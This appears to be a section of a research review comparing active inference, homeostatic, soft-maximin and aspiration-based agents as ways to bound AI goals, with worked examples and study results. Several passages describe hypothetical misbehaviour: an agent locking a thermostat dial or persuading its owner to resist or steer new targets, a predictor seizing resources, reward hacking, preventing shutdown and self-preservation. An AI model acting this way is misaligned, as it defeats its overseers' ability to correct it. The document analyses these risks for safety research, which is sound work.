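Da Costa and colleagues use a T-shaped maze in which an agent starts at the junction and has two steps. One of the two top arms pays $1,000 for every step spent there, the other costs $1,000, and a cue in the bottom arm shows which is which. If the agent checks the cue first, it is sure to end with $1,000. If it guesses, it ends with $2,000 when right and nothing when wrong, because it loses $1,000 on the first step and wins it back by crossing over on the second. Both plans average $1,000. Da Costa and colleagues report that the active inference agent checks the cue, while an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to choose that over guessing.

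They concede that a small change to the reward removes the difference. If the loss is $1,001 instead of $1,000, and waiting at the junction costs $1, the reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like theirs. They reply that nobody can say whether the right figure is $1,001 or $1,005, and that in a complicated environment the choice could change behaviour in unexpected ways. They would rather keep the true reward and build caution into the decision rule.

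In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) objects that economists have had a principled way to do this since the eighteenth century, which is to value each extra dollar less than the one before. With a square-root utility and amounts in thousands, the guess is worth $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ and the cue is worth 1, so the agent checks the cue. On this view, the comparison in the maze is with only one kind of reward maximiser, a risk-neutral one.

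If the logarithm of the preference equals the dollar reward, the active inference agent in this example should be indifferent between the two plans, just like the reward maximiser. The +1,000 and −1,000 of a guess cancel on average for both agents. The active inference agent also starts out equally unsure which arm pays under either plan, so its risk score over the two steps is the same for both. The ambiguity is zero for both plans because every state gives one definite observation. The designer could make the agent prefer one plan by making the loss count for more than 1,000, but this is the tuning that Da Costa and colleagues wanted to avoid.

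Kuhn gives an example of such a tie. A paraglider can try for a mountain 1 km high with a 60% chance of reaching the top, or one 1.5 km high with a 40% chance, and falls into a chasm if the attempt fails. Both options have an expected height of 0.6 km and the same amount of uncertainty, so the active inference agent is indifferent between them. A person for whom each extra metre is worth a little less than the one before would choose the safer mountain.

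An active inference agent with a bell-shaped preference avoids many gambles, but only because its penalty grows with the square of the distance from the preferred state. A homeostatic learner with a squared drive is cautious for the same reason.

### A preferred amount of uncertainty

The two kinds of agent still differ. Suppose someone's preference is 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for tea. An agent that maximises expected log-preference always picks coffee. An active inference agent tries to match the preferred distribution instead. Its risk term is zero when it predicts a 70/30 mixture and 0.36 when it predicts coffee with certainty.

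How much this affects behaviour depends on how the agent uses the scores to pick a policy. Suppose it has only two policies, one that always leads to coffee, with a score of 0.36, and one that always leads to tea, with a score of 1.20. If it picks each policy with probability proportional to $\exp(-G)$, it will drink coffee 70% of the time. If it picks the policy with the lowest score, as in one version of the algorithm that Da Costa and colleagues give, it will always drink coffee.

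The difference matters most where policies vary in how tightly they control an outcome. Return to the heated room, and suppose that the thermometer reveals the temperature exactly, so that ambiguity is zero. The agent expects the temperature to be centred on the set-point with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Kuhn splits the risk term into an expected penalty minus the entropy of the prediction, and for two bell curves with the same centre this gives

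$$\text{risk} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma_P^2} - \ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_P} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The first term is the expected squared penalty, which shrinks as control gets tighter. The second term comes from the entropy and grows without limit as the spread approaches zero. The table gives the results for a preference with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The middle column leaves out a constant.

| Predicted spread | Expected log-preference (higher is better) | Risk (lower is better) |
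|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | −2.000 | 0.81 |
| 1 °C | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 °C | −0.125 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 °C | −0.005 | 1.81 |

An agent that maximises expected log-preference does better with every reduction in temperature spread. It would install a second boiler to reduce the spread from 1 °C to 0.1 °C, and would still gain a little from a third. An active inference agent has the best possible score at a spread of 1 °C, so the second boiler would worsen its score.

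Suppose the agent in the first section, which kept gaining from guarding its 100 paperclips, instead has a preference that gives 100 paperclips a probability of 0.99 and 99 paperclips a probability of 0.01. With a 1% chance of being one short, its prediction matches its preference, so its risk is zero. If it buys scales, a lock and a guard and cuts that chance to 0.01%, its risk rises to about 0.009. This objective therefore penalizes over-securing the target, without a separate penalty for effort.

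This is a better argument for active inference than most of its advocates make, but it depends on the width of the preference. If the designer assigns a probability of 0.999999 to 100 paperclips and 0.000001 to 99, the same precautions reduce the risk from 0.082 to 0.0004, and the agent buys the lock. A narrow preference makes the penalty for missing the target so large that the entropy term has little effect. If only one outcome is acceptable, the agent gains from every increase in certainty, as a maximiser does. Designers tend to write narrow goals because they usually know what result they want but have no particular amount of error in mind.

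Even a wide bell-curve preference allows only small variations. When the standard deviation is 1 °C, a 1% chance of a burst pipe that leaves the room ten degrees off adds about 0.44 to the risk. The agent therefore tolerates ordinary fluctuations but has good reason to prevent rare large departures, and being switched off may be one of them.

The preference for spread can also cause problems. An agent whose heating is too steady would lower its risk score by making the temperature vary more. That would be a nuisance in a living room, but a surgical robot that made its movements less precise for the same reason would be dangerous. Because the spread is in the agent's predictions, uncertainty about what will happen lowers the risk score just as effectively as real variation does.

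### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

Torresan and colleagues encountered this last effect in a December 2025 study of how the form of the preference changes what an agent does. Their agents had to cross a 3×3 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. They could see which square they were on, but had to learn what each move did and, with no record of their past moves, infer those too. Each agent compared 256 sequences of four moves, six of which reach the goal. The researchers trained four kinds of agent, ten of each, for 200 episodes.

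Agents with a hard preference placed nearly all the probability on one square, while those with a soft preference spread it out, with more on squares nearer the target. Some agents also had goal shaping, meaning a different preference for each time step, which together traced a route. The others had the final goal as their preference at every step.

| Preference | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with shaping | Every agent reached the goal from episode 8 onwards |
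| Soft, with shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, without shaping | Sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% success in most episodes |
| Hard, without shaping | The same pattern with a smaller drop, but slightly less time at the goal overall |

Without shaping, the soft-preference agents were on the goal square 15% of the time and the hard-preference agents 14.2%. The maximum was 20%, because an agent reaches the goal on the last of five steps. With only ten agents of each kind in one tiny maze, the difference is too small to draw conclusions from.

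The unshaped agents failed because they came to give low risk scores to sequences of moves that they had rarely tried and that didn't lead to the goal. To see how this can happen, suppose a hard preference gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. At each step, a policy that is certain to put the agent on a wrong square has a risk of 4.6. A policy whose outcome is completely unknown has a risk of only 1.9, because a flat prediction is closer to the preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square. Even the best route passes through three wrong squares, for a total risk of 13.9 over four steps. The unknown policy totals 7.6, so it looks better.

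The agents still succeeded fairly often, partly because of how they chose their moves. For each possible move, they added up the probabilities of all the policies that had that move next, and the six good routes all consist of moves down or to the right. A separate term also lowered the probability of policies that fitted poorly with what the agent had seen.

Torresan and colleagues regard the effect as partly useful, since it pushes agents to try things they know little about. The unshaped agents eventually found all six routes and might cope better if one were blocked. But an agent in a dangerous setting should be wary of plans whose consequences it can't predict, and in this study the term called "risk" made such plans more attractive. Soft preferences weakened the effect. The study measured how well agents find their way, and it provides little direct evidence about safety because it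 didn't include hazards or any resource that an agent could take too much of.

### The dispute over the formula

Several researchers doubt that expected free energy follows from the free energy principle. Variational free energy, which agents minimise in perception, has one accepted definition, but Champion, Bowman and colleagues found four formulas in use for expected free energy. Their paper, *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, examines whether all four can be derived from a single starting point.

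One option is to start from the mismatch between predicted and preferred observations, plus ambiguity. All four formulas can be derived from this starting point, two of them only as upper limits on the score, but nobody has given a rigorous reason for choosing it. The other option is to start from the mismatch between predicted and preferred states. This choice has a justification in the literature, but only two of the four formulas follow from it.

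The choice also restricts what a designer can ask for. If a sensor gives the right one of two readings 60% of the time, even an agent that could fix the true state completely would see the favoured reading only 60% of the time. A designer who asks for that reading 80% of the time, and who also needs preferences over the true state, would have to assign the two states probabilities of 2 and −1, which is impossible. Champion and colleagues therefore consider it safer to define preferences over states, but they note that the states in deep learning systems are often hard to interpret. An agent with preferences over readings might also satisfy them by tampering with the sensor, which a later section discusses.

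In 2023, Friston and co-authors defended expected free energy by deriving it from the physics of systems with almost no random fluctuation. All four formulas agree in such systems because observations fully reveal the states. The ambiguity term is redundant there, but Friston and co-authors keep it in applications so that agents seek out clear information. Champion and colleagues accept the derivation for this special case but say that the general case remains open. They add that working active inference agents plainly exist, whatever the status of the proofs.

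The heated room falls within the special case, so all four formulas give it the same preferred spread. But Walters and colleagues describe a rival score, the free energy of the future, in which the information term has the opposite sign. An agent that used it would have no preferred spread and would keep gaining from tighter control. They suggest using this score for safety-critical work, because it discourages exploration, and the usual score for fields such as research or the arts. *Active inference* defends the usual score by arguing that it produces the curiosity seen in real animals. That is a reasonable basis for a theory of behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect safety.

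### A test with simulated cars

Walters and colleagues simulated a highway with 24 cars, twelve of which were aggressive background traffic. The other twelve could drive in a "Hotshot" style, which tolerates tailgating and abrupt lane changes, or in a "Defensive" style. Some of these twelve had a gatekeeper, a program that could switch the car between styles.

Every five time steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, ten steps ahead, and calculated the expected loss. The loss combined collisions, distance from a target speed, and closeness to other cars. Each gatekeeper then averaged its figure with those of its neighbours. A car switched to Defensive when the average rose above 2.2 and back to Hotshot when it fell below 1.8. The gap between the thresholds was there to stop the car from switching back and forth repeatedly. The researchers ran each set-up 1,200 times for up to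 80 steps.

A fleet with gatekeepers in four of its twelve cars had slightly fewer crashes than one in which all twelve drove as Hotshots. With gatekeepers in all twelve, crashes stayed close to the all-Defensive fleet's level for the first half of the run and then rose above it. Around step 25, this fleet had a lower loss than either the all-Hotshot or the all-Defensive fleet, because it kept much of the Hotshots' speed. For most of the run only 10 to 40% of the cars were in Defensive mode.

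The result shows that a monitor that looks ahead can make reckless drivers safer, but it is hardly evidence for active inference. The drivers followed fixed rules, and the gatekeepers turned losses into preferences with the exponential formula above. Walters and colleagues dropped the entropy terms because the simulated cars were fully visible to the gatekeepers. They say the remaining measure is identical to discounted expected utility, so a conventional reward-based monitor would have made the same decisions. Dropping the entropy terms also removed the preferred spread, the one feature that might have distinguished the gatekeepers from such a monitor.

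The researchers also assumed that their loss function was correct, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when preferences are badly specified. In their design, only the gatekeeper knows the true preferences, which gives the driver less opportunity to game them. This idea is still untested, because the drivers in the experiment followed fixed rules and didn't try to game anything.

### Surprise and correction

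Wen proposes to build active inference agents out of large language models, with beliefs and preferences written in plain English so that people can read and change them. The case for corrigibility is that an agent that minimises surprise will respond to corrective feedback. But when an active inference agent plans, how surprising it finds an outcome depends on its preferences. An agent that strongly prefers to keep running will find a shutdown very surprising and has a reason to prevent it. It will accept correction only if someone has written preferences for it that make being corrected an ordinary and acceptable event.

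Some researchers close to the theory share the doubt. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025), who is affiliated with VERSES, imagines a powerful text predictor that seizes resources so that it receives only inputs that are easy to predict. Kiefer adds in a footnote, "In polite circles, this is called 'active inference'." Kiefer argues that software agents remain prone to reward hacking even when they minimise free energy, because real motivation requires hardware whose physical fluctuations drive the agent's choices. This argument is philosophical, with no experiment behind it, and most engineers would not accept its premise about hardware, but the worry about predictable inputs doesn't depend on it.

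Wen calls the work conceptual and its predictions hypothetical. Wen expects the agents to develop strategies for managing resources and preserving themselves, and recommends watching how obsolete agents behave when they are about to be phased out. As a safeguard, Wen would require agents to state any such goals in plain language as extensions of their core preferences, but acknowledges that a language model's words may not reflect what it is computing. Wen suggests testing whether agents respond to correction in the middle of a task and whether they keep their original constraints under pressure to perform, but doesn't run these tests.

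## What do proposals for several bounded goals ask of an AI system?

Pihlakas would give an AI system many goals at once, each with its own set-point, and score it on all of them together. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* condenses posts from 2017 and 2018. The idea also comes from practice, since Pihlakas has used goals of this kind for 15 years in software for workforce planning. The simplest score is a weighted sum of squared deviations:

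$$U = -\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_i^*)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the current level of quantity $i$, $x_i^*$ is its set-point and $w_i$ is a weight for its importance. The best possible score is zero. With equal weights, $U$ is the negative of Keramati and Gutkin's drive with $n = 2$ and $m = 1$. Some goals require the agent to leave things alone, for example a set-point of zero people harmed.

Pihlakas expects four benefits: the agent can't neglect one goal to overdo another, it rests when it has finished, it accepts interruptions and new targets, and no single goal has enormous stakes. The formula supports some of these claims much better than others.

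### What the formula delivers

Squaring each goal's error makes the agent favour whichever goal is furthest off, but the weights can undo much of this. If two goals are each 10 units short, their weights are 9 and 1, and the agent has 10 units to divide between them, it does best to give 9 to the first and 1 to the second. Pihlakas also argues that a massive effort on one goal pulls the others off target and so becomes hard to justify. That is true only if the effort disturbs other goals that the agent has been given. A factory agent with set-points only for output, cost and staff safety has no reason to avoid polluting a river.

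The agent can also rest once every deviation is zero, unless it keeps working because it doubts that it has reached the target, as with the guarded paperclips in the first section. It also matters whether the goal is to reach a level or to maintain it. In the discussion under Pihlakas's post, one commenter points out that someone who orders 100 paperclips will probably take them away, so the agent needn't keep the number at 100. The formula doesn't capture this sensible reading of the order. If $x$ is the number of paperclips in the bin, a customer who takes 30 of them lowers the agent's score by 900 points, and the agent has to refill the bin or stop the customer. The designer would have to define $x$ as the number of paperclips made instead.

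The claim about limited stakes holds for gains but not for losses. With a squared penalty, an agent 3 units from its target can gain at most 9 points by closing the gap, but its losses can grow without limit. A designer could cap the loss from each goal at, say, 100 points, but this would weaken the incentive to balance the goals. If two goals are each 20 units short and the agent has 20 units to allocate, an even split leaves each goal 10 short and scores −200. Giving everything to one goal scores −100, because the cap limits the other goal's loss to 100. Without the cap, giving everything to one goal would score −400, so the even split would be better.

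Getting an agent to accept new targets requires the most additions to the formula. Pihlakas argues that a homeostatic agent assumes by design that its set-points may change, so it has little reason to plan far ahead, and that an agent at equilibrium has no strong incentive to prevent new tasks. But the formula does not refer to future set-points. Suppose an agent keeps a room at 20 °C and learns that its owner will raise the target to 23 °C tomorrow. If the agent judges tomorrow by today's set-point, a room at 23 °C will score −9 at every step, while a room held at 20 °C by a locked dial will score 0, so the agent has a reason to lock the dial.

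A designer could make the agent ignore the future, but then it couldn't prepare for a cold night either. The designer could instead score each moment by the set-point in force at that moment. The agent then loses nothing when the set-point rises, but it can gain by influencing which set-point is chosen. If its heater can't get the room above 17 °C, it would benefit from persuading the owner to ask for 17. Pihlakas recognises that an agent should neither resist changes nor induce them, and says that the details still need to be worked out and tested.

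Pihlakas also suggests including goals such as being agreeable and not harming the operators, which would act as a partial off switch. These goals might well help, but a designer could also give them to a maximiser. Interruption is also a problem, because an agent whose needs grow back drifts off target while it is switched off. Pihlakas worries that people may come to depend on a system too much to shut it down, and suggests that a shutdown command could slow it gradually instead.

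### Stopping at enough and sharing out

Pihlakas distinguishes two kinds of balancing, which are holding a single quantity near its target and spreading attention across several. A rule can spread attention across quantities without keeping them near their targets. In an example that shows this, food and drink each have a set-point of 10, and an agent has 20 units to divide between them. The table also includes a case in which the agent has 40 units and takes them all.

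| Rule | 20 food, 0 drink | 15 food, 5 drink | 10 of each | 20 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Minus the squared deviations | −200 | −50 | 0 | −200 |
| Logarithmic returns, $\ln(x+1)$ for each | 3.04 | 4.56 | 4.80 | 6.09 |

A plain sum is the same however the agent divides the 20 units, so if food is even slightly easier to get, the agent will collect only food. The squared and logarithmic rules both give the even split a higher score. They differ in the last column, where the extra units lower the score under the squared rule but raise it under the logarithmic rule.

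Pihlakas would use set-points for final goals, such as bodily needs. Instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving other things, often have no natural upper limit, as with money or protection against future risks. For these, Pihlakas would use diminishing returns, which economists also assume when they describe what people want.

Adding one such goal means the agent never completely finishes. With logarithmic returns, doubling a large fortune is always worth about 0.69 points. The set-points still restrain the agent, because even a million-fold increase in its money is worth only about 14 points, as much as it loses by being 3.7 units away from one set-point of weight 1. But if it can get richer without disturbing its set-points, it has a reason to keep doing so indefinitely.

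### Soft maximin and ranked goals

Maximin is a rule that judges an arrangement by whoever is worst off. Applied to the example, it gives 15 food and 5 drink a score of 5, and 10 of each a score of 10. With dozens of goals this becomes rigid, since an improvement to any goal but the worst counts for nothing. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, proposed a softer version that transforms the value of each goal and then adds up the results. Their preferred transformation, called SFELLA, is

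$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

If $x$ is the distance above the set-point, 5 surplus units of food add 1.8 points and 5 missing units of drink subtract 147. The agent will therefore give up a lot of surplus to avoid a shortage. But $f$ never stops rising, so 20 of each still scores higher than 10 of each, and soft maximin balances the goals without setting an upper limit on any of them.

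Smith and colleagues compared it with thresholded lexicographic ordering, which ranks the goals and sets a threshold for each one except the last. The agent compares two plans on the most important goal first, treating all values above that goal's threshold as equal, and considers the next goal only if the plans tie. Vamplew and colleagues had used this ordering in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021) to put avoiding side effects ahead of the task.

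The test used four of their small grid worlds. In two, the agent carries bottles that it might drop, and in the others it has to get past a box or through some doors. It receives one reward for the task and another for avoiding side effects, and the researchers judge it by a separate score that it is not given. Agents learned for 5,000 episodes and then ran for another 100, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

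| World | SFELLA, while learning | Ranked goals, while learning | SFELLA, after learning | Ranked goals, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Box | −10.29 | 10.76 | 4.36 | 40.00 |

SFELLA learned faster than the ranked goals in three of the worlds and ended level with them, but it did much worse in the box world. There the agent can push the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slower route that moves it reversibly. The safe route scores 40 and the corner −4. SFELLA averaged 4.36, which 19 safe agents and 81 unsafe ones would produce. SFELLA also scored 40 when the researchers multiplied the side-effect reward by ten, but both methods put the box in the corner when the reward was divided by ten. The safety of both methods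 therefore depended on the scale of the side-effect reward.

Smith and colleagues also tried a rule close to Pihlakas's formula, which squares the side-effect term and leaves the task reward unchanged. It did no better than a plain sum, but the test was unsuitable because the grid worlds reported the change in side effects from one step to the next rather than the current deviation, which the rule needs.

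In another experiment, the agent moved between a food tile and a drink tile separated by a gap. While it was on one tile, the other resource ran down. An agent that added up its rewards settled on one resource to avoid the reward it would lose by travelling, as the plain sum in the food and drink example would suggest. An agent using SFELLA collected both, as did one using an older rule called MORE, which gives almost no credit for surpluses.

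The researchers then added a gold tile, where the agent also used up food and drink, and raised the value of the gold to 16 times that of the food. SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold, compared with 40 for MORE. Smith and colleagues regard this as a success because, per 1,000 steps, the agent gained close to 100 points of gold and lost about 2 points in food and drink. But its supplies of food and drink were now shrinking, which a living animal could not sustain. A designer who wants certain needs always to be met would have to add a firmer rule.

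Ranking the goals supplies that firmness but has drawbacks. If food comes first with a threshold of 10 and the agent has only 10 units to split between food and drink, it takes 10 food and no drink, while the squared rule would take 5 of each. The last goal has no threshold, so the agent pursues it without limit. An agent can also freeze. In the bottle worlds, it may pick up two bottles and then find every step towards the destination too risky, because it might drop one. Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with very many goals could freeze often, since almost any action harms some goal a little. They suggest that a frozen agent should ask a person for help.

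Learning is a separate problem. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) showed that the usual algorithm fails, with or without discounting, in a maze where reaching the exit comes first and avoiding bad tiles second. Suppose the exit gives 1 point and the threshold is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a move that is two steps from the exit is worth only 0.9, so nearly every move falls below the threshold and the agent ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every move from which the agent could still reach the exit later is worth the full point, so the agent never needs to go there. Vamplew and colleagues had earlier found another failure, which occurs when the first goal gives rewards along the way and the algorithm doesn't account for those the agent has already received.

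Tercan and Prabhu's alternative adjusts the policy directly and limits changes that would harm a more important goal. It reached 90% success in 4 of 10 runs on the exit problem and in 7 of 10 on a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first. Skalse et al. (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithms converge to the right policy, but Tercan and Prabhu note that these algorithms require a strict ranking without thresholds. If food ranks above drink, for example, 20 food and no drink is better than 10 of each. The proof therefore does not cover goals that are met once they reach a threshold.

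### Aiming for an average

SatisfIA, a volunteer research project, tries to avoid maximising altogether. Its designers give the agent an "aspiration", a value or range that the expected total of some quantity should equal or fall within. A maximiser would satisfy an aspiration of at least ten paperclips, but not one of exactly ten.

The agent needs a model of the world that predicts what each action leads to, which it uses to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve. At each step it picks one action that would undershoot the aspiration and one that would overshoot it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the aspiration. It then updates the aspiration for the next step. If the model is correct and the aspiration is achievable, the method provably meets it.

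*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several quantities at once. An agent could aim, for example, to buy ten apples or oranges in total for no more than €1 each. The designer sets the acceptable combinations, so the agent never has to convert fruit and money into a single score. The proof assumes a finite world in which the agent never returns to an earlier state, and the agent must know the probabilities of all outcomes.

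The main weakness is that the average can match the target even when individual outcomes are far from it. In one of the project's own examples, an agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days and aims for one apple in total. The basic method tosses a coin each day, so the agent gets exactly one apple only half the time. Tossing a coin between 20 food with no drink and 20 drink with no food also gives the desired average of 10 each, but the squared rule scores that gamble at −200. The project warns that an agent asked to restore the Earth's average temperature could gamble between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

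Many policies can meet the same aspiration, and the designers hope to use this freedom to choose moderate ones. Simple rules have not worked well. In one example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. A rule against aspirations near the edge of what is achievable made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. A rule against large daily harvests made it wait four days, so it had to harvest the maximum on the last two. Dima and colleagues propose longer-term criteria, such as limiting the disorder the agent could cause if it malfunctioned. They advise against strictly minimising any such quantity, since that would bring back the problem of a badly specified objective. The project leaves aside the possibility that the agent gets a maximiser to do its work.

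### Switching, hopeless targets and recurring needs

One of several difficulties Pihlakas concedes is how often to switch between needs. An agent that always attends to the larger shortfall may spend most of its time travelling. If food and drink are ten steps apart and the agent collects for one step per visit, it spends only 9% of its time collecting. With visits of 40 steps this rises to 80%, but each need then goes unattended for 60 steps at a time. Even SFELLA, which tolerates temporary imbalance better than MORE, spent 32% of its steps in the gap between food and drink. An agent can work out a sensible compromise by adding up its squared deviations over a long enough plan, but not by looking only at the present.

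Unreachable targets cause a more serious problem, because squaring gives the most weight to the largest shortfall. Suppose one goal is 100 units short and improves by only 0.1 per hour of work, while another is 5 units short and improves by 1. An hour on the first gains about 20 points, and an hour on the second gains 9. The agent therefore works on the nearly hopeless goal and neglects the other until it is more than ten units short. Pihlakas says that the agent needs some form of triage, or giving up on certain goals, but the formula has no rule for this. A cap on losses would provide one, but as described earlier, the agent may then also abandon goals it could have helped.

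Other needs are easy to satisfy but keep coming back. Someone who has had enough novelty today will want more tomorrow, so the need is bounded at any one time but not over a lifetime. Pihlakas calls such objectives "rate-limited" and argues that the limit helps protect renewable resources. The limit slows consumption, but an agent that expects to need food every day for a century may still have reason to secure a century's supply.

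The result also depends on how finely the designer divides up a goal. A shortfall of 100 units adds a penalty of 10,000 points if the designer records it for a group as a whole, but only 100 points if the designer records it as one unit for each of 100 people. Pihlakas warns that splitting up a large harm in this way could let an agent exploit the measure, and suggests tracking harms at several levels.

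### One preference distribution over many outcomes

An active inference agent can have the same kind of goals. As the previous section showed, independent bell-shaped preferences add up to a sum of squared penalties. This is Pihlakas's formula with the sign reversed and a weight of $w_i = 1/(2\sigma_i^2)$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the preference for quantity $i$. Each weight is therefore half the preference's precision, $1/\sigma_i^2$. Expected free energy also includes entropy and ambiguity terms.

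The translation lets a designer set the weights by stating how much variation is acceptable in temperature and in water, instead of deciding how many litres are worth one degree. If the acceptable variation is 0.5 °C and 2 litres, being 1 °C off costs 2 points and being 2 litres off costs 0.5. The designer still has to choose those figures well, and the box world showed how much can depend on such choices.

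The difficulties with set-points also apply here. A target that the agent can't reach still has the steepest penalty, and an agent that plans with its current preferences has the same reason to resist new ones. Spreading a small amount of probability evenly over all possible outcomes would cap the penalty, but it would also make the agent more willing to abandon a goal that is far off target.

A joint distribution can express preferences that a separate squared penalty for each goal can't. If a designer wants food and drink to rise and fall together, they might give them a correlation of 0.8 and standard deviations of 1. The penalty is then 0.56 points for being one unit short of both, but 5 points for being one unit short of food and one unit over on drink. With independent preferences, the penalty would be 1 point in both cases.

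Dima and colleagues contrast their own method with active inference, in which an agent's goal can be any probability distribution over its observations. They consider this class of goals too broad for studying many questions formally. But a preferred distribution specifies more than an average. If the preferences are independent bell curves of standard deviation 1 around 10 food and 10 drink, the coin toss between all food and all drink has an expected penalty of 100, compared with 0 for the even split. The coin toss still meets the aspiration exactly, because it averages 10 of each.

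## Have simulated homeostatic agents avoided overconsumption and balanced their needs?

A homeostatic agent loses reward by going past its set-point, so it should stop once it has enough. Some simulated agents have still overconsumed. A few did so only while learning. Others did so even after they had learned well, because they received a bonus regardless of need, read their internal state late or had a set-point that moved.

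### A bonus for tasty food

Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals judge the reward from food or water by its taste, but their internal state changes by the amount they actually take in. An agent like this can misjudge what its actions supply and still stop in nearly the right place, provided that it has a prompt and accurate reading of its own state. In one of McFarland's experiments, animals received some of their water by mouth and the rest through a tube to the stomach. They stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with two simulated animals. One received a full unit by mouth each time it pecked a key. The other received half a unit by mouth and half by tube, so it learned to expect only half a unit and pecked more slowly, but both stopped at the set-point.

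To get overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus $T$, which very tasty food earns regardless of need:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t) + T$$

Suppose drive is the squared distance from the set-point, a meal provides 10 units and $T$ is 200. For an animal at its set-point, another meal adds 100 to the drive but earns a bonus of 200, so the animal eats. At 10 units above the set-point, the next meal would add 300 to the drive, which exceeds the bonus, so the animal stops. In general, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set-point by $T/(2K)$, which is 10 units here. If the meal were equally tasty but provided only 5 units, the effective set-point would be 20 units too high.

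In the simulation, animals started 50 units below their set-point. Those given ordinary food settled at the set-point, while those given tasty food of the same nutritional value settled above it and ate more in total. When animals could choose between the two, they preferred the tasty food and again settled above the set-point.

Keramati and Gutkin point out that the same formula describes an animal that underestimates its internal state by $T/(2K)$. Someone who only saw an agent overconsume therefore couldn't tell whether it had an unwanted bonus, a wrong target or a faulty sensor. Designers can easily introduce such a bonus by accident. For example, if a stock-control agent is meant to keep 100 items on the shelf and its designer adds 200 points for each completed delivery of 10 items, it will keep about 110.

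The simulation shows that a bonus is enough to cause overeating, but Keramati and Gutkin added the bonus to produce it. They had some grounds for doing so, since drugs that stimulate the brain's dopamine receptors can make people or animals eat long after they have met their energy needs. The reviewers, whose comments eLife published, had also said that obesity and drug-taking seem to contradict a homeostatic theory.

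### Moving set-points and late effects

*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) explains rising drug use by a set-point that moves. In the model, cocaine quickly raises an internal quantity, probably related to dopamine, which falls again as the body clears the drug. An infusion is rewarding while this quantity is below its set-point. Each infusion also raises the set-point slightly, up to a maximum, and the set-point falls back without the drug, down to a minimum.

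The model reproduces experiments in which rats pressed a lever for cocaine in daily sessions. With one hour of access a day, their intake stayed low and stable. With six hours, it climbed over several days to 200% above the intake of the one-hour rats. The table shows why session length matters. In it, the set-point rises by 7 units for each hour of access and falls by 1 unit for each hour without. These figures are invented, but they give the same break-even point as the simulation, three hours of access a day.

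| Access per day | Rise during access | Possible fall afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 | 23 | Back at the floor before the next session |
| 3 hours | 21 | 21 | No lasting change |
| 6 hours | 42 | 18 | 24 units higher each day, up to the ceiling |

A higher set-point takes more cocaine to maintain, because the body clears the drug faster when there is more of it. If the body clears a tenth of the drug every ten minutes, the animal needs 2 units every ten minutes to stay at a level of 20 and 4 units to stay at 40. The set-point recovers slowly, and in the simulation it had not fully returned to its original level after five weeks of restricted access.

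These simulated animals have a two-sided target and plan well, yet their consumption keeps growing because consuming changes the target. An artificial agent would have the same problem if its designer based the target on past use, for example by setting next year's energy budget at this year's consumption plus a safety margin. A fixed ceiling would limit the growth, as it does in the model.

Punishment worked less well on animals whose set-point had risen. When experimenters paired cocaine with electric shocks, both groups of rats soon cut back. After the shocks stopped, the six-hour rats quickly returned to their old rate, but the one-hour rats did not. In the model, a shock is a fixed penalty. With a squared drive, a dose of 10 units and a shock penalty of 500 points, taking the drug is worthwhile only when the animal is more than 30 units below its set-point. An animal with a set-point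 of 50 can fall that far, so it tries the drug again and finds that the shocks have stopped, while an animal with a set-point of 20 never does. A fixed penalty for overuse may therefore stop working on an artificial agent if its target drifts upwards.

Within a session, the simulated animals overshoot for a different reason. They start with no cocaine in their bodies and take several doses in quick succession. Each dose takes a little time to work fully, so they keep pressing the lever after they have taken enough, then pause while the excess clears. Keramati and colleagues predict that both the burst and the pause will shrink if the lever stays inactive for 20 seconds after each dose instead of 4, because the animal can then judge the drug's effect more accurately before it can press again.

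Any agent with a slow sensor can overshoot its set-point in the same way. Suppose an agent is 40 units short, takes 10 units at a time and has a meter that lags three helpings behind. The meter shows the set-point only after seven helpings, when the agent is 30 units over. The designer could make the agent wait between helpings, or have it keep count of what it has taken that the meter has not yet registered.

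Keramati and colleagues also tested a prediction on 21 real rats. An animal trying to stay as close as possible to its set-point should wait until it is half a dose below, so that the next dose takes it half a dose above. With 20-unit doses, it would wait until it was 10 units below. If the doses then shrank to 2.5 units without warning, it would need four in quick succession to get back to its set-point. Older models, in which animals take a dose as soon as they drop below the set-point, predict no such burst. When the researchers cut the dose to an eighth after an hour, the first two gaps between doses were significantly shorter than the later ones.

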